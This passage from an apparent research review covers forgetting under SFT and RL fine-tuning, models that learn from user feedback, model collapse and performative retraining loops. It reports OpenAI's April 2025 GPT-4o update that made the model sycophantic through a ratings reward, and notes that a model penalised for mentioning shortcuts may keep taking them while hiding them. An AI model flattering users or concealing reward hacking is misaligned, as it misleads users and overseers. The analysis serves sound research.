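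| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

The fairest comparison is Qwen on general knowledge, where SFT and GRPO produced nearly the same gain. Scores elsewhere fell 14.6 points with SFT and 0.2 points with GRPO. SFT learned the new task much better than GRPO only on instructions, where it gained about seven points more with each model.

GRPO's penalty for drifting probably doesn't explain its advantage, because removing the penalty made little difference except when Chen and colleagues trained Llama models to follow instructions. Comparing answers within a group doesn't seem to explain it either, since REINFORCE makes no such comparison and also caused only small losses.

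The SFT answers in the table came from a much larger Llama model. Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct answers that each model had produced before training began, but the models still forgot a lot. When the models instead generated fresh answers at the start of each pass through the data, they forgot little or nothing and learned at least about as much as they did from the larger model's answers. This takes much less compute than generating new answers at every step, as RL does. A model's own answers evidently stop protecting well against forgetting once the model has changed too much since producing them.

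Some of the measured forgetting may not be permanent. After SFT on the arithmetic puzzle, Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against GPT-4 in a test of conversation fell from 41.6% to 0%. The model may have kept its ability to hold a conversation but learned to treat every request like a puzzle. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work in which a well-chosen prompt or a little retraining restored lost abilities. Even if an ability can be restored this way, a user who asks the model an ordinary question can still get a bad answer.

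### What the two studies leave open

Chen and colleagues question how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Across their smaller models, its correlation with losses on other tasks was only 0.52. For Llama 3.2 1B on general knowledge, SFT on its own earlier answers produced a divergence of 39 and a loss of 34.6 points, while SFT on the larger model's answers produced a higher divergence of 48 but a smaller loss of 28.9 points. The correlation combines tasks whose divergences differ greatly in scale, with those on the arithmetic puzzle running into the hundreds, so the relationship within one task could be stronger. But a given divergence doesn't correspond to the same amount of forgetting on every task.

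The evidence on model size is also mixed. Shenfeld and colleagues found the same trade-off between new and old skills in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion weights trained with SFT. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained five models to be safe and then fine-tuned them on the maths problems in GSM8K. Safety and helpfulness scores fell as the divergence grew, but larger models, up to 32 billion weights, lost less.

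Sabbaghi and colleagues point out that most remedies work only if whoever later fine-tunes the model uses them. They instead prepare the model in advance, by training it to keep a high reward even after the worst change to its answers within a fixed divergence. In practice, this gives extra weight to the model's worst answers during training. When they later fine-tuned maths models on programming, the models prepared this way kept 22% higher accuracy on a maths test than models trained with ordinary GRPO.

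RL can also make a model lose old knowledge. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, this began to happen when the new task was far from anything the model already did.

The most important limit for the refinement loop is that both studies of RL and SFT trained each model on only one new task, not on several in sequence. GRPO's loss of 0.2 points on Qwen might be noise, or it might add up to 20 points over 100 updates. Even if a model diverges only slightly at each step, many steps in the same direction can take it far from where it started.

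### Learning during use

Some systems try to learn continually from the tasks they perform for users. In *CLaaS*, Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) describe one that stores a model's conversations and a score for each, then uses them to train a LoRA adapter while the model keeps working. They tested it on Qwen3-8B, which had to obey complicated rules while another model, which adapted as Qwen3-8B improved, tried to persuade it to break them.

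The untrained model followed the rules 27.2% of the time. Adding earlier conversations to its prompt, without changing its weights, gave 24.1%. The best training method, which uses written feedback as well as scores, reached 75.2%. Some of the test scenarios had also appeared in training, so the trained model's average of 61.2% on scenarios it had not yet seen is a better estimate of what it learned. Its score on earlier scenarios fell by an average of 4.2 points from its peak, compared with 8.9 points for the prompting method.

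These are good results against an attacker that kept searching, but Fallah and colleagues used a stream of only 100 scenarios, divided into five groups of 20. They measured forgetting only on earlier groups of the same task, so they would have missed any damage to the model's maths or general knowledge. With one of the simpler methods, replaying each conversation for up to 25 updates helped, but allowing 50 made training unstable because the stored answers no longer resembled what the current model would write.

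Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, followed much longer streams, though with smaller models. Qwen3 0.6B tried to buy products in a simulated shop each day, and each night a program trained its adapter on the attempts a judge had accepted. The study includes 127 such runs on two tasks, some lasting a simulated year. When the judge had access to the true outcome, the model's score rose from 15 to 64 out of 100 in two weeks and was still 61 after a year. When the model judged its own work using the user's comments, its average score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. Three of the five self-judged runs ended at zero. Three other adapter designs, meant to protect earlier learning, did not stop the decline over two weeks.

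The year-long success is encouraging, but it comes from a single run, and the model learned something very simple. At first it bought a product in 19% of the test tasks. After two weeks of training on true outcomes, it bought one in 99%, but the products matched the requests no better than before. Nobody measured whether it had lost other skills.

Such a loss did occur in the second task, a customer-service simulation. The models practised airline and retail problems for 30 days and learned only from conversations that had actually succeeded. The larger model, with 1.7 billion weights, improved from 28% to 35% on airline problems but fell from 11% to 6% on retail and from 32% to 10% on telecom, which it never practised. About three quarters of the successful conversations concerned airlines, so the training favoured the practised problems that the model already handled better. Each test had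 at most 40 problems, but the telecom score fell in all six runs, including those with the smaller model.

This result also shows that on-policy data has limits. The models were learning from their own recent successes, much as in the version of SFT that worked for Chen and colleagues, but this was not enough to protect old skills over a month of nightly updates.

### When users reward the wrong answers

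Kongsilp also tried a separate judge that read only the user's reaction. People often thank an assistant that has failed, and one version of the judge classified "thank you so much for trying" as a sign of success. In three of that version's five runs in the shop, the model learned from such failures on the first night, and its performance fell almost to zero and never recovered.

With a stricter judge, which accepted only clear verdicts, four of five runs were still at 53 to 60 after two weeks. By day 60 they had fallen to between 9 and 22, although at most 10% of their lessons were failures. They received only about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 when the judge had access to the outcome, but Kongsilp does not establish what caused the decline.

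In the customer-service task, even reading the customers' reactions perfectly would not have shown whether the model had succeeded. Customers could not see the database that recorded whether it had, for example, cancelled the right flight, and many sincerely thanked it after a failure. As a result, 80% of the accepted lessons were failures, and the larger model's overall score fell from 23% to 4%. All the users in these experiments were simulated, and real people may be harder or easier to read.

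In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

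A small change in the weight of one reward can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the total reward is

$$R=(1-w)\,R_{\text{main}}+w\,R_{\text{ratings}}$$

For example, an honest answer might score 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight $w$ and the main reward has weight $1 - w$, the flattering answer gets the higher total score when $w$ is above 0.4. OpenAI has not published the real weights, and it describes its explanation as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the change the ratings caused.

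OpenAI's usual tests missed the update's sycophancy because none of those used to decide on a release measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

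If training penalises a model for describing shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may learn to keep taking the shortcuts without mentioning them.

### When the data react to the model

Users adapt to a chatbot as it changes, so each round of retraining affects the data for the next. *Performative Prediction* (2023) reviews the mathematics of such loops. In a simple case, a model predicts a single number $\theta$, and people react so that the true average becomes $a+\varepsilon\theta$. Retraining on the new average gives

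$$\theta_{t+1}=a+\varepsilon\,\theta_t$$

With $a=1$, $\varepsilon=0.5$ and a starting prediction of 0, the predictions are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. If $\varepsilon$ is 1.5, they grow without limit. Retraining therefore settles only if people react weakly enough. Even then, the model only fits the data it helped to create, and another model might have served people better. *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity* (2024) adds that simple retraining never fully settles if each round uses a limited sample. It proposes a penalised form of retraining to correct this.

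In *Failure Modes in AI Retraining Dynamics*, Banihashem, Collina and colleagues apply similar reasoning to AI systems that learn from their users. In their model, the AI and its users have the same goal, but a prompt only partly reveals what a user wants. At each update, the AI adopts whatever looks best on the data so far, without trying alternatives to learn more.

A system retrained on its users' inputs can stop improving. For example, if a chatbot handles long requests badly, users may stop sending them, leaving the next version no data to learn from. Banihashem and colleagues prove that every version of their problem has some chance, possibly small, of stalling at a suboptimal outcome. In some versions, the system ends up worse than it was before any retraining. Their results show that these failures can happen even when both sides have good intentions, but the model is too simplified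 to show how common they are in real chatbots.

### Training on a model's own text

A more extreme loop leaves out users and trains each model on text written by the previous model. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) did this with OPT-125m, a small language model, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They fine-tuned it on Wikipedia articles, had it write continuations of the same passages, and trained the next generation on those continuations.

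The damage was measured as perplexity on real articles. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. Perplexity rose from 20 to 28 over the generations when retraining used none of the original text, but the loss was minor when a random 10% of that text was mixed in each time. The method of generating text probably contributed to the damage, because it searched for highly probable continuations and so left out unusual ones even in the first generation.

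Rare patterns would eventually disappear even without this bias. If a pattern makes up a share $q$ of the data, a sample of $M$ examples misses it with probability

$$(1-q)^M$$

A sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing a pattern that occurs once in 1,000. If the pattern is missing, a model that copies the sample's proportions exactly will never produce it, and neither will any model trained only on that model's output. Adding 100 random examples of the original data in each generation gives the pattern about a 10% chance of returning each time. This matters for brittleness because rare inputs are often the ones a model already fails on.

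Later work has concentrated on keeping real data in the training set. According to *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026), some researchers keep real data from every generation, and others add fresh real data in carefully chosen proportions. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and cites a proof that a high enough share of real data is critical for stability.

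*Context Collapse* (2026) cites a theoretical result in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. This is compatible with the mild losses Shumailov and colleagues found when 90% of the data was synthetic, because a model can stop benefiting from more data without losing what it has already learned.

Chen and colleagues found that retraining a model on its own answers protects its old skills, while Shumailov and colleagues found that retraining a model on its own text degrades it. The main difference is that a program had checked the answers in Chen and colleagues' study, which added information the model did not have. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) studies this kind of filtering in linear regression, a much simpler setting than language. Filtering can make a harmful round of retraining helpful, but the result depends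 on how much synthetic data is used, how strict the filter is and whether it is biased.

*SynthSentry* (2026) notes that the available remedies assume that the developer controls the loop, knows which model produced the text or has correct labels. A developer who retrains a model on checked failures can meet these conditions, but someone who collects unlabelled text from the web, which increasingly comes from other models, usually cannot.
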